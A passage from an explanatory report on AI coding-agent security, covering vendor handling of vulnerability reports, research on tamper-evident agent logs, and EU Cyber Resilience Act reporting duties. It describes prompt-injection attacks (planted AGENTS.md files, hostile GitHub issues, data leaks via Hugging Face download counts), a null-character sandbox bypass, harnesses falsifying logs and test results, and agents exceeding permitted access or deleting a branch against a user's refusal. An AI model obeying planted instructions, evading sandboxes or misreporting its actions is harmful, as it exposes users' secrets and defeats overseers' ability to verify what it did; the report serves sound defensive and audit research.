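Weizman responds that developers don't really have a choice. A tool is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust, Weizman told Help Net Security, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the prompt gives users "zero protection". This goes too far, since a developer who becomes suspicious and declines is protected, and Anthropic fixes flaws that bypass the prompt. But the prompt is still a weak protection, because developers must accept it to use the tool in that folder. Neither Weizman nor the vendors give figures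 for how often developers decline.

Tomer Niv of Tego AI points out that the tools ask users whether they trust a folder before they have seen anything the project does. The answer also stays in effect afterward. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Forever, which began with a file on a customer's computer. Codex obeys an instruction file called `AGENTS.md` only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once someone has used Codex there, and a website can save a file to it without a click. In Forever's tests, Codex then installed the attacker's package in more than 90% of attempts.

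Claude Code was harder to fool. Forever planted its own file, which asked Claude to save a settings change that sent its requests through the attacker's server. The file presented the server as a company gateway. Claude saved the change in about half the tests. The requests carried the user's login token, and Forever used a captured token to take over the account. In both attacks, the user had trusted the folder before the file was added, so they could not have taken the file into account.

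On automated test servers, Claude Code runs non-interactively, so the trust question, which is the only point of authorisation under Anthropic's model, never appears. Anthropic's official GitHub Action also enables a project's MCP servers automatically. Adversa AI opened a test project this way and received every environment variable on the server, including a secret it had planted. Anthropic could reply that whoever set up the workflow chose to run it on strangers' code, but that is fair only if the documentation makes the consequence clear.

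Anthropic also treats similar risks differently. If a project's settings would turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. If the settings approve an MCP server, which can run any program without the model's involvement, no second warning appears. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. This does not explain why the MCP setting, the more powerful of the two, has no such warning.

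The vendors' case is strongest where the user asks the agent to build or run the project, and weakest for the tools' browsers. Users don't expect that looking at a financial report will expose their SSH keys, and ordinary browsers have long prevented it. Two vendors had tried to confine local pages to the project folder, which suggests that they didn't think trusting a folder should give its pages access to the rest of the disk either. A failure of that limit is a bug in the tool, even when the user has trusted the folder.

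A better dialog would help with MCP servers, but it would have to show the command that the server runs and preselect "no". A list of names like Gemini CLI's would not be enough, because a malicious server can have a harmless name. Adversa AI's malicious example is called "linter", the name of a common type of code checker.

### Keys that any Cursor extension can read

Cursor used a similar argument about software the user has installed. Paz reports in *CursorJacking* that Cursor keeps API keys and session tokens in an ordinary database file instead of the operating system's protected storage. Any extension can read the file, even one that requests no permissions. LayerX, the security company that did the research, rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but said that users are responsible for defining their trust boundary, and that any malicious program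 with access to local files could do the same. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026), Cursor had not changed this behaviour by 28 April.

Protected storage would stop the simplest theft, which here takes one database query. Cursor is right that it would not stop every malicious extension, since an extension already runs code on the developer's machine. Six months later, Cursor's own marketplace served the altered Claude Code extension. A developer who installed it had followed the usual advice to use a known publisher and an official source, and could hardly have judged better what to trust.

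Other researchers think a flaw still matters even if the attacker must already be able to run code locally. *CVE-2026-7574*, an advisory from June 2026, concerns the virtual machine that Claude Desktop starts for its Cowork feature. Claude Desktop checked that the machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker, but not that its contents were unchanged. A program running as the user could alter the image, and Claude Desktop would use the altered image at the next start. The advisory's estimated severity is 8.7, although the attacker needs to be able to run code locally, as in Cursor's case.

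### Reports that vendors accepted

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Novee Security presented reports of attacks that did not involve a trusted folder. Novee examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in automated workflows on the vendors' own public GitHub projects, where the agents read issues that anyone can open. According to SC Media, hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run code on the workflow's server, which might expose API tokens and let the attacker change the project. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) adds that customers could be exposed in the same way, because the vendors shipped them similar default settings.

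Novee also found a way for Claude Code to leak data through requests that look harmless. According to the public advisory, copied in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026), Hugging Face counts each request for certain files as a download. An attacker could create 16 projects there for each character of a secret key, one for every possible value, and plant an instruction telling Claude to fetch a file from the project that matches each character. The requests contain no secret, but the attacker can work out the key from the download counts. Anthropic fixed the flaw, credited Novee and published it as CVE-2026-54316, even though most users received the fix automatically.

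Microsoft has both received and made reports of this kind of flaw. In June, Microsoft (2026) described how Anthropic's GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when Claude processed untrusted issues. A stranger who writes an issue has never passed a trust check, so a vendor can't cite one in its defense. The vendors' own projects were also at risk in Novee's tests, which gave the vendors a direct reason to act.

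Anthropic has also accepted reports in which the agent went beyond a specific permission. In CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, Claude controlled Finder and Terminal, which the user had not approved, and ran commands. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 and fixed it in version 2.1.243, and a retest confirmed the fix.

These answers show the scope of Anthropic's programme in practice:

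| Report | How the attack got past the user | Anthropic's answer | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point's two flaws | Project settings took effect before the trust question | Accepted | CVE numbers |
| TrustFall | Project settings started a program after the question | Declined | None from Anthropic |
| Tego AI | A link pulled in an outside file after the question | Closed as informative | None from Anthropic |
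| Forever, Claude Desktop | A local page read the disk | Declined | None from Anthropic |
| Noma, SneakPeek | A local page read the disk | Accepted, 8.7 | No CVE by 15 October, according to Blanco |
| Novee, download counts | Untrusted text made Claude leak data | Accepted | CVE-2026-54316 |
| CodeAnt AI | Claude used unapproved applications | Accepted, 7.7 | Pending when CodeAnt AI wrote |

Anthropic's answers in the first three rows follow a predictable pattern, but the two reports on local pages do not fit it. A published rule could settle such cases in advance, for example by stating that a flaw counts as a vulnerability whenever a file the user only views can reach outside the project.

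A researcher's legal risk also depends on where the test runs. Forever attacked its own computer, whereas Novee's demonstrations ran code on servers that the vendors managed. A vendor's promise not to take legal action and a precise statement of which systems researchers may test matter far more for work like Novee's.

### Fixes that users never heard about

A vendor can also accept a report of a flaw, or find the flaw first, and fix it without telling anyone. Xakep's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox that the researcher Aonan Guan reported. The sandbox let commands connect only to approved addresses. If a company had approved every address ending in `.google.com`, an attacker could request an address made up of `attacker.com`, an invisible null character and `.google.com`. The filter matched the approved ending,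 but the operating system stopped reading at the null character and connected to `attacker.com`.

The flaw had existed since Anthropic released the sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic says it found the problem before Guan's report and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026. Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90. Anthropic published no advisory or CVE number for it. An earlier sandbox flaw, which turned a rule blocking all outgoing traffic into one allowing all of it, did get a CVE number. But Anthropic assigned that number to a component called sandbox-runtime, so someone watching for Claude Code advisories could have missed it.

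Guan argues that a broken sandbox is worse than none, because people without one know they are unprotected. Users of the broken versions may have let an agent read hostile web pages because they assumed it couldn't send anything out. As with the gap in Copilot's log, the fix doesn't help with earlier sessions. Only a notice would prompt users to check their network records and replace exposed keys.

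Guan also showed that planted text in GitHub comments and pull-request titles could take over agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, an attack he called Comment and Control. VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, writes that all three vendors paid him bounties, but none issued a CVE number or an advisory. A vendor's silence is harder to defend after it pays a bounty than after it refuses a report, because by paying it has accepted that the report had value. Vendors can also publish advisories for prompt injection, as Anthropic did for Novee's flaw.

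Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that a malicious website could steal a developer's files through Live Preview, a Microsoft extension for VS Code with more than 11 million downloads. According to OX Security, which found the flaw, Microsoft fixed it quietly in September 2025 and assigned no CVE number.

### After a refusal

When a vendor declines a report, the researcher can publish it without waiting for a fix. After Anthropic declined its report, Adversa AI also tested three competing tools and concluded that the problem was a shared convention that no single vendor could repair.

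Attackers also learn from published research. Forever's research appeared while the holes in Codex and VS Code were unpatched, so its advice on checking trusted projects mattered as much as its description of the attack. Adversa AI gave a complete defence for Claude Code. An administrator or a single developer can add a managed settings file to the machine to block MCP servers approved by a project. No file in a downloaded project can override it.

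Getting a CVE number after a refusal is harder. An appeal to a numbering authority of last resort, possible since August 2026, works only if the vendor accepts that the flaw exists, which a vendor that calls the behaviour intended has not done. Getting a number used to be easier when the vendor did not respond. OX Security reported three other extension flaws in July and August 2025 and got no answer from the maintainers, and all three appeared with CVE numbers in February 2026 through MITRE, which maintains the CVE list. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* also describes the registration of three CVE numbers for flaws the company's researchers found in Claude Code.

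Reporting the attack again in a form that the vendor's threat model covers may be more effective. TrustFall involves no trust question when it runs on an automated server, so a report limited to that case would avoid Anthropic's main objection. For VS Code, Forever could point out that Anthropic rated a page's escape from its project folder 8.7 for severity and fixed it, and ask Microsoft why the same escape is acceptable in its editor.

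## Research designs for agent logs that can be checked

De Swardt could not verify Anthropic's claim that a stolen session key explained his usage, and Amazon's customers could not verify the company's claim that the planted instruction never worked, because nobody outside either company could test its records. Researchers have measured how little current agent logs can establish, and they have designed logs that an outsider could check.

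### What present traces leave out

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is annotated with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error happened. They then tested three ways of having a language model identify both. The best score was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

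For coding tools, identifying the step that caused a failure matters more than identifying the agent, because naming the agent explains nothing when a developer uses only one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, and notes that a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

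The 14.2% is an early baseline, and later methods do better on the same dataset, Who&When. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, though step accuracy is still well below agent accuracy. *DeFA* (2026) also reports gains by tracing links between steps, meaning which steps used information from which earlier ones. But it relies on a model to infer those links from the log, and a missed or mistaken link can lead to the wrong answer, especially in long runs. The harness could have recorded the links when it assembled the text for each step.

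In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found other gaps when they replayed recorded agent runs from three collections of security tests through MonPoly, a program that checks a sequence of events against formal rules. One rule required an approval before any irreversible action. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of the calls but no real timestamps. Because the rules couldn't rely on recorded approvals, they flagged any action of a risky type. On AgentDojo, they caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

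These figures describe test collections, not agent logs in general. In an AgentDojo run, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent must ask before changing a booking or order. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. Claude Code and Codex can also export permission decisions in their telemetry.

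Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and *trust domain*, which indicates how far to trust the source.

One of their tests shows what such fields can add. Two runs in a simulated bank make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run the payee is a known supplier, and in the other it is an account number that appears only in a malicious email. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only payees missing from the account's records caught 70% of attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 harmless runs. Planting one line formatted like an account record then let 94% of the flagged transfers through. Counting a payee as known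 only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made stopped this trick completely and caught just as many attacks. A log therefore needs to link each result to the call that produced it.

### Recording what the harness does between tool calls

A harness also changes the model's context between tool calls. For example, when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called *compaction*. A developer might tell an agent never to touch the production database, and the summary might leave this out. If the agent later deleted a table from that database, a log of prompts and tool calls would make it look as if the agent had ignored an instruction that was still in its context.

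Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, proposed recording every such movement of information. They cite a test in which compaction kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. Their design has the harness write a record at eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What happens | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output or a web page enters the prompt | Its source and how far to trust it |
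| Context assembly | Rule files and saved memories enter the prompt | Fingerprints of the files |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | Which constraints it kept or dropped |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later sessions | Where the content came from |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | Which entries it merged or replaced |
| Action | The agent changes a file or calls a service | The arguments, the approval and how often the agent has used that approval |
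| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which copies it restored |
| Delegation | The agent gives a subagent a task | The task's origin and the permissions passed on |

Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and half contained one of six planted faults, such as a dropped constraint or an approval that the agent used again after a rollback.

| Type of log | Faults caught | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step found |
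|---|---|---|---|
| Standard event log (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs contributed most. Without them, the design found the correct step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. The records added little overhead. Each typically took between 12 and 82 millionths of a second to write, and the average size was 524 bytes.

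Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, and each fault matches a transfer that their records cover, so the 98.3% is not comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When. The result shows that the records contain enough information to locate known faults, but it doesn't measure how often the method would work on failures in ordinary use. The design assumes that the harness is honest and that the operator can't rewrite the stored records.

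### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A *hash function* turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too. In a *hash chain*, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1}, record_i)`

Here `H` is the hash function, `record_i` is the i-th entry in the log, and `h_0` is a fixed starting value. Shah and Kathrotia chain their transfer records this way. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions from a separate machine, also includes a sequence number in each hash calculation, so the checking program can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

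Suppose Ana refuses to let her agent delete a branch, the agent deletes it anyway, and someone later changes "refuses" to "approves" in the log. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Record | Stored code | Code recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, Ana asks the agent to tidy the repository | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 02:04, Ana ~~refuses~~ approves deletion of the branch `payments` | `b94a` | `e35d` |
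| 3 | 02:05, the agent deletes `payments` | `2f60` | `91c8` |

An investigator who recalculates the codes finds that entry 2 gives `e35d`, not the stored `b94a`. If the editor also replaced the code of entry 2, the mismatch would move to entry 3, because `2f60` was calculated from `b94a`. But anyone who can write to the whole file can replace both codes and make the chain consistent again.

The remedy is a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest code that another party holds. If Ana's employer receives `2f60` at 02:06, a log that ends in `91c8` can't be the original. The employer can tell this without seeing any of the records. It matters who holds the copy because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a protected log that stays within the operator's own systems still depends on trusting the operator.

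*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts its checkpoints on a public blockchain, for disputes between organisations that don't accept each other's systems as neutral. It combines the codes of many events into a single 32-byte value and publishes only that value. In tests with synthetic data, publishing one checkpoint per 100 events cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. The newest events can still be rewritten until the next checkpoint. A vendor and a customer could get much of the same protection more simply if the vendor sent the customer the latest code every few minutes.

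### What a valid chain can hide

A chain protects only the entries the harness wrote, so the audit log that omitted the files Copilot had read would have passed every check described so far.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the paper examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

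Gaps also occur unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls, though each record looked complete.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing separate recording programs at five points, including every call to the model and every tool call, and numbering the entries at each point. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing. The method works only for actions that pass through one of those points.

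Dai and colleagues built a similar outside record, which they call a *ledger*, and compared it with the harness's own log. One part of the ledger holds all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other holds every process the agent starts and every file it changes. The comparison, or *reconciliation*, finds omissions, which are in the ledger but not in the log, and invented or changed entries, which are in the log but not in the ledger.

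In the main test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found gaps in 15 of them that SWE-agent itself had left. Readers who had only the log did much worse. On an earlier set of records, the most accurate language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the unaltered ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. Yet the language models could name the bug the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. A log can therefore be very useful for finding a bug even if it is poor evidence that the events in it happened.

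The comparison needs some tuning for each log format. In a test with five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it would also have flagged 37 of 115 untouched records if the researchers had not added exceptions after seeing them. They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to get false entries past the check. New text never got through, but copies of genuine sentences got through in all 35 attempts. After a one-line fix, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

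Recording the traffic with the model is not enough if the harness falsifies what it sends to the model. Dai and colleagues made a harness change the result of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the traffic also contained the false result. The record of processes still showed that the test program had reported a failure, which exposed all 11 falsified results. The tasks took seven minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a session of several hours.

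Companies already have parts of such a ledger. Anthropic does one half of this comparison when it marks replies in a Claude Enterprise transcript as `client_asserted` because they don't match its own copy. That copy could also show that someone had deleted a reply from the file on a developer's laptop. But it isn't independent evidence in a dispute between Anthropic and a customer, because Anthropic makes the harness and runs the server. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and has turned on logging there, Amazon has a third-party record.

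### What "every action is logged" would take to prove

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt the method of an assurance engagement, in which an auditor checks a statement against suitable criteria, to claims of this kind. Before anyone reads a log, the person making the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or can't decide it. Two claims that vendors of logging products might make need the following:

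| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Every external action is logged | Each action with its identifier and the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action took a path which no record covers |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a hash chain, checked against a checkpoint that another party holds, and a comparison with a record that the agent doesn't write | That nobody could tamper with the log, and that nothing happened outside the second record |

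Zhao and colleagues also prove that a hash chain alone can't show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent may send emails only with permission. In one case, it sends emails A and B with permission and logs both. In another, it also sends email C without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log, hash chain, signatures and checkpoints are the same in both cases, so someone who reads only these can't tell whether every email had permission.

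A second record can show that a log is incomplete. In an example Zhao and colleagues constructed to teach the method, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four. The log therefore doesn't record everything that left the account. The fourth email still doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because a person could have used the same account. One proven violation would contradict the claim that the agent followed the rule, but supporting that claim requires evidence about every action.

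The source of the second record depends on what the coding agent did. GitHub's records can serve for a push to a repository, and records from a company's network gateway can serve for downloads. Changes to files on a laptop don't pass through any comparable system, so a company would have to record them with separate software that the agent can't control.

Zhao and colleagues also treat a "yes" in the agent's interface as weak evidence of approval, because the software being audited wrote it. By that standard, an approval in Claude Code's telemetry shows only that the program recorded an answer under Ana's account. To show that a person authorised the action, a separate system would have to issue the permission and log exactly what it covered.

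### The draft standard for audit records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a draft called the AI Identity Management System, or AIMS. The September 2026 version, which Zhao and colleagues examined, requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven specified fields.

One field gives the action the agent requested, but no field has to give the details that determine its effect. A record could therefore comply by stating "send email" without the recipient, or "write file" without the path. A record without the path would be no help in a case like GhostApproval, where the dispute was about which file the tool changed. The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose do include the object and recipient. OWASP, a software security non-profit, also asks for these details in its list of risks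 for AI agents.

AIMS lets each organisation set its own policy and decide what counts as compliance. Like any list of fields, it cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding the missing details to the minimum fields and having standards bodies ask every organisation to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action. AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty.

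### HarnessAudit

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses using evidence from outside the agent's own account. Their framework, HarnessAudit, sets up a task with simulated services, such as a customer database, and a hidden list of rules about what each agent may use or share. While the agents work, it collects their tool calls and messages, and it copies the state of the services before and after the run. It loads the hidden rules only when the run is over, so agents can't adapt to them. A test that checked only whether a refund was issued correctly would pass an agent that also opened another customer's file on the way.

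The researchers ran 210 tasks on ten combinations of model and harness, and every combination broke rules often. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 out of 1 for completing tasks but 0.21 for staying within the files and records it was allowed to use. Codex with ChatGPT-5.4 scored 0.76 and 0.14. The highest overall score in the results table is 0.41, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw harness, although the text gives the best score as 0.32. Scoring is severe, as each serious violation deducts 0.30 and even using an unnecessary tool deducts 0.15. Only 10 of the 210 tasks involved software engineering, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

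Liu and colleagues write that all their evidence comes from channels that agents can't manipulate, but their appendix only partly supports this. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the framework gets the tool calls and messages from session files that the harness writes. In an ordinary Claude Code installation, the agent can edit these files. The copies of the simulated services are stronger evidence, since they would show an unauthorised change to a customer's record even if the session file left it out. They would not show an unauthorised reading of the record, because reading doesn't change it. Nothing suggests that an agent altered its files during the tests, but a harness that silently dropped calls, as SWE-agent did, would have scored better than it deserved. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay* would solve that problem.

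### Separate views of one record

A second record creates another copy of the data it holds, and the theft of traces at Cursor shows what such copies can expose. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields needed for the verdict in the second record. For the email claim, these would be the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, and the permission, but not the text.

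If a hash chain covers fingerprints of the contents instead of the contents themselves, the contents can be deleted without breaking the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase the text of old entries, and the log still proves that the system allowed or refused an action at a certain time. Shah and Kathrotia recommend calculating some of the fingerprints with a secret key. A vendor could do the same for passwords in traces.

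Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one log rarely suits everyone who needs it. They propose separate views for different readers, all drawn from the same record and carrying the same action identifier. Suppose the branch that Ana's agent deleted belonged to her colleague Ben. The views might look like this:

| Reader | What the view shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
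| Ana, the user | Her request, her refusal, the deletion and how to undo it | Other people's sessions |
| An auditor | The permission in force, the source of each decision, and the result of comparing the two records | Prompts and file contents, unless the auditor has a reason to open them |
| Ben, the affected colleague | Which branch the agent deleted and when, on whose authority, who is responsible and how to ask for a correction | Ana's prompts and files |

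The shared identifier keeps the explanations consistent with each other. If each view also included the hash of the original entry, Ben and the auditor could confirm that they were looking at the same event without Ben seeing the rest of the log.

Public accounts of agents mostly lack the third view. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, two a way to reverse or repair an action, and one a way for someone to challenge an action. One person did most of the classification, and a system may have controls that its documents don't mention, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are in products. Someone in Ben's position has no access to Ana's tool and may not know that an agent was involved. He can't find the record of what happened to his branch unless the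 company notifies him and gives him the identifier.

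## What the law requires vendors to report and to log

The law would probably not help Ben, whose branch an agent deleted. Laws that require software companies to disclose security failures each protect something specific, such as personal data or investors, and they rarely cover a colleague's code. The law that fits coding tools best is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

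### Which tools the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware that connects to a device or network. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Anthropic is therefore the manufacturer of Claude Code, and Cursor is the manufacturer of its editor, even though it built the editor on VS Code. The duties also apply to companies with no office in the EU if they place products on the EU market, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

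The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says the authorities will probably rely on it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the guidance covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software that they only access remotely. Claude Code is therefore a product under the Act, while Claude's website on its own is not.

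A vendor's servers count as part of the product if the vendor is responsible for their software and the product can't perform one of its functions without them. Claude Code needs a model to do anything useful, so the servers on which Anthropic runs the model probably count. If a customer uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's servers probably don't count, because Anthropic isn't responsible for them.

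Codex's command-line program is free and open source, but the Act probably still applies to it because it covers open-source software that a company supplies commercially. The Act's preamble gives the example of a company that offers a platform through which it sells other services. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* notes that code shared publicly without commercial intent is generally outside the Act, so a hobbyist who publishes a free MCP server would normally have no duty to report an attack on it.

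### What a manufacturer has to report

An *actively exploited vulnerability* is a flaw in the product that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used on a system without the owner's permission. GhostApproval, SymJack and TrustFall don't qualify on the published evidence, because researchers demonstrated them on test machines. If a criminal used one of these attacks, the vendor could not avoid reporting it just by calling it outside its threat model. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no such exception. Anthropic could still argue that a trust dialog that works as designed isn't a flaw.

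The evidence requirement also favours vendors with poor records, because a vendor that can't work out how an attacker got in may never have reliable evidence that the attacker used a particular flaw.

A *severe incident* is an event that harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that leads or could lead to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems. It doesn't require a flaw in the product. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

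The tampered Amazon Q extension would have met this definition, even though its malicious code did not work. Amazon removed the malicious script late on 18 July 2025, so under these rules it would have had to send the authorities a first report by late on 19 July. It told users on 23 July.

The duty did not exist then, and it covers only some earlier attacks. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026, but it must report an old attack that it learns of after that date. The duty also covers old versions of a product, including those the company no longer sells.

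### When the 24 hours start

The time limits start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the Commission's guidance, it is aware once a first assessment gives it reasonable certainty that someone has exploited a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has occurred. It doesn't need to know the cause, the attacker or the extent of the damage by then. It must make the assessment promptly, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving a report unexamined.

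The first sign of trouble with a coding tool is often a message to customer support, as it was for De Swardt. According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the guidance doesn't require weekend staff, so a message that arrives after hours and goes unnoticed doesn't start the reporting clock. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of Copla, argues more strictly that once a customer tells an account manager about an attack, the company knows, even if its security team doesn't. The two views are compatible if the clock starts when someone at the company reads the message. A company that reads it on Friday afternoon and leaves it until Monday may then already be late.

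Suppose Ana's employer finds the stranger's key in her login list and writes to the vendor at 16:30 on Friday 6 November 2026. The vendor's staff read the message on Saturday morning. They compare her session trace with the project she downloaded, and by 10:00 they are reasonably sure that an attacker used a misleading approval prompt to add the key. The vendor releases a fix on Thursday 12 November.

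| Report | Deadline | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after awareness | Sunday 8 November, 10:00 |
| Notification | 72 hours after awareness | Tuesday 10 November, 10:00 |
| Final report, exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Thursday 26 November |
| Final report, severe incident | One month after the notification | 10 December, if the vendor notified on 10 November |

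The early warning lists the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. For a severe incident, it also states whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. The notification describes the product, the attack, and the measures the manufacturer has taken or users can take. The final report covers the severity and impact. For an exploited flaw, it also covers the fix and whatever the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

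For a vulnerability, the deadline for the final report depends on when a remedy is available. If the vendor in Ana's case took six months to produce any remedy, its final report would be due two weeks after that. Article 14, which contains the reporting duties, sets no deadline for the remedy itself.

### Who receives the reports, and what users learn

The manufacturer files its reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the company makes its security decisions. If the company has no base in the EU, the report goes to the CSIRT of the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has no representative, the country of its importers or distributors is used, and failing that, the country with the most users. The CSIRT passes the report to its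 counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but may delay doing so for security reasons, for example while researchers and a vendor are still coordinating disclosure. The reports are not public.

Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, of the vulnerability or incident, and to advise them on protective measures "where necessary". Users should therefore hear about an exploited flaw even if they don't need to act, which is more than they got under Microsoft's old policy on CVE numbers. The guidance lets manufacturers leave out technical details that would help attackers.

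The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users. If the manufacturer doesn't tell them in good time, the CSIRT may do so itself. The CSIRT may also, after consulting the manufacturer, inform the public about a severe incident or require the manufacturer to do so.

### The first three months

The Single Reporting Platform opened on the day the duties began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a basic, English-only first version in which a company types each report into a web form. ENISA warns that a report sent to the wrong country's CSIRT may be invalid, in which case the company has to file it again.

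The platform also miscalculated the 72-hour deadline, setting it at 48 hours after the early warning, according to ENISA's answers of 15 October. A company that sent its early warning after two hours would see its notification marked overdue 22 hours too soon. The same update added instructions for cancelling a report sent by mistake, so some manufacturers had presumably sent one. According to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an upgrade on 20 October changed how a company adds backup staff who can file reports.

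It is harder to tell whether manufacturers are complying. ENISA's pages give no count of reports, and its first trend report isn't due until September 2028. Dan Jones of the security company Tanium writes in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the September deadline "passed quietly", and that at many suppliers the same engineers draft the early warning and look for a fix. Bakas thinks boards are still planning for December 2027, when products will need a CE mark to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

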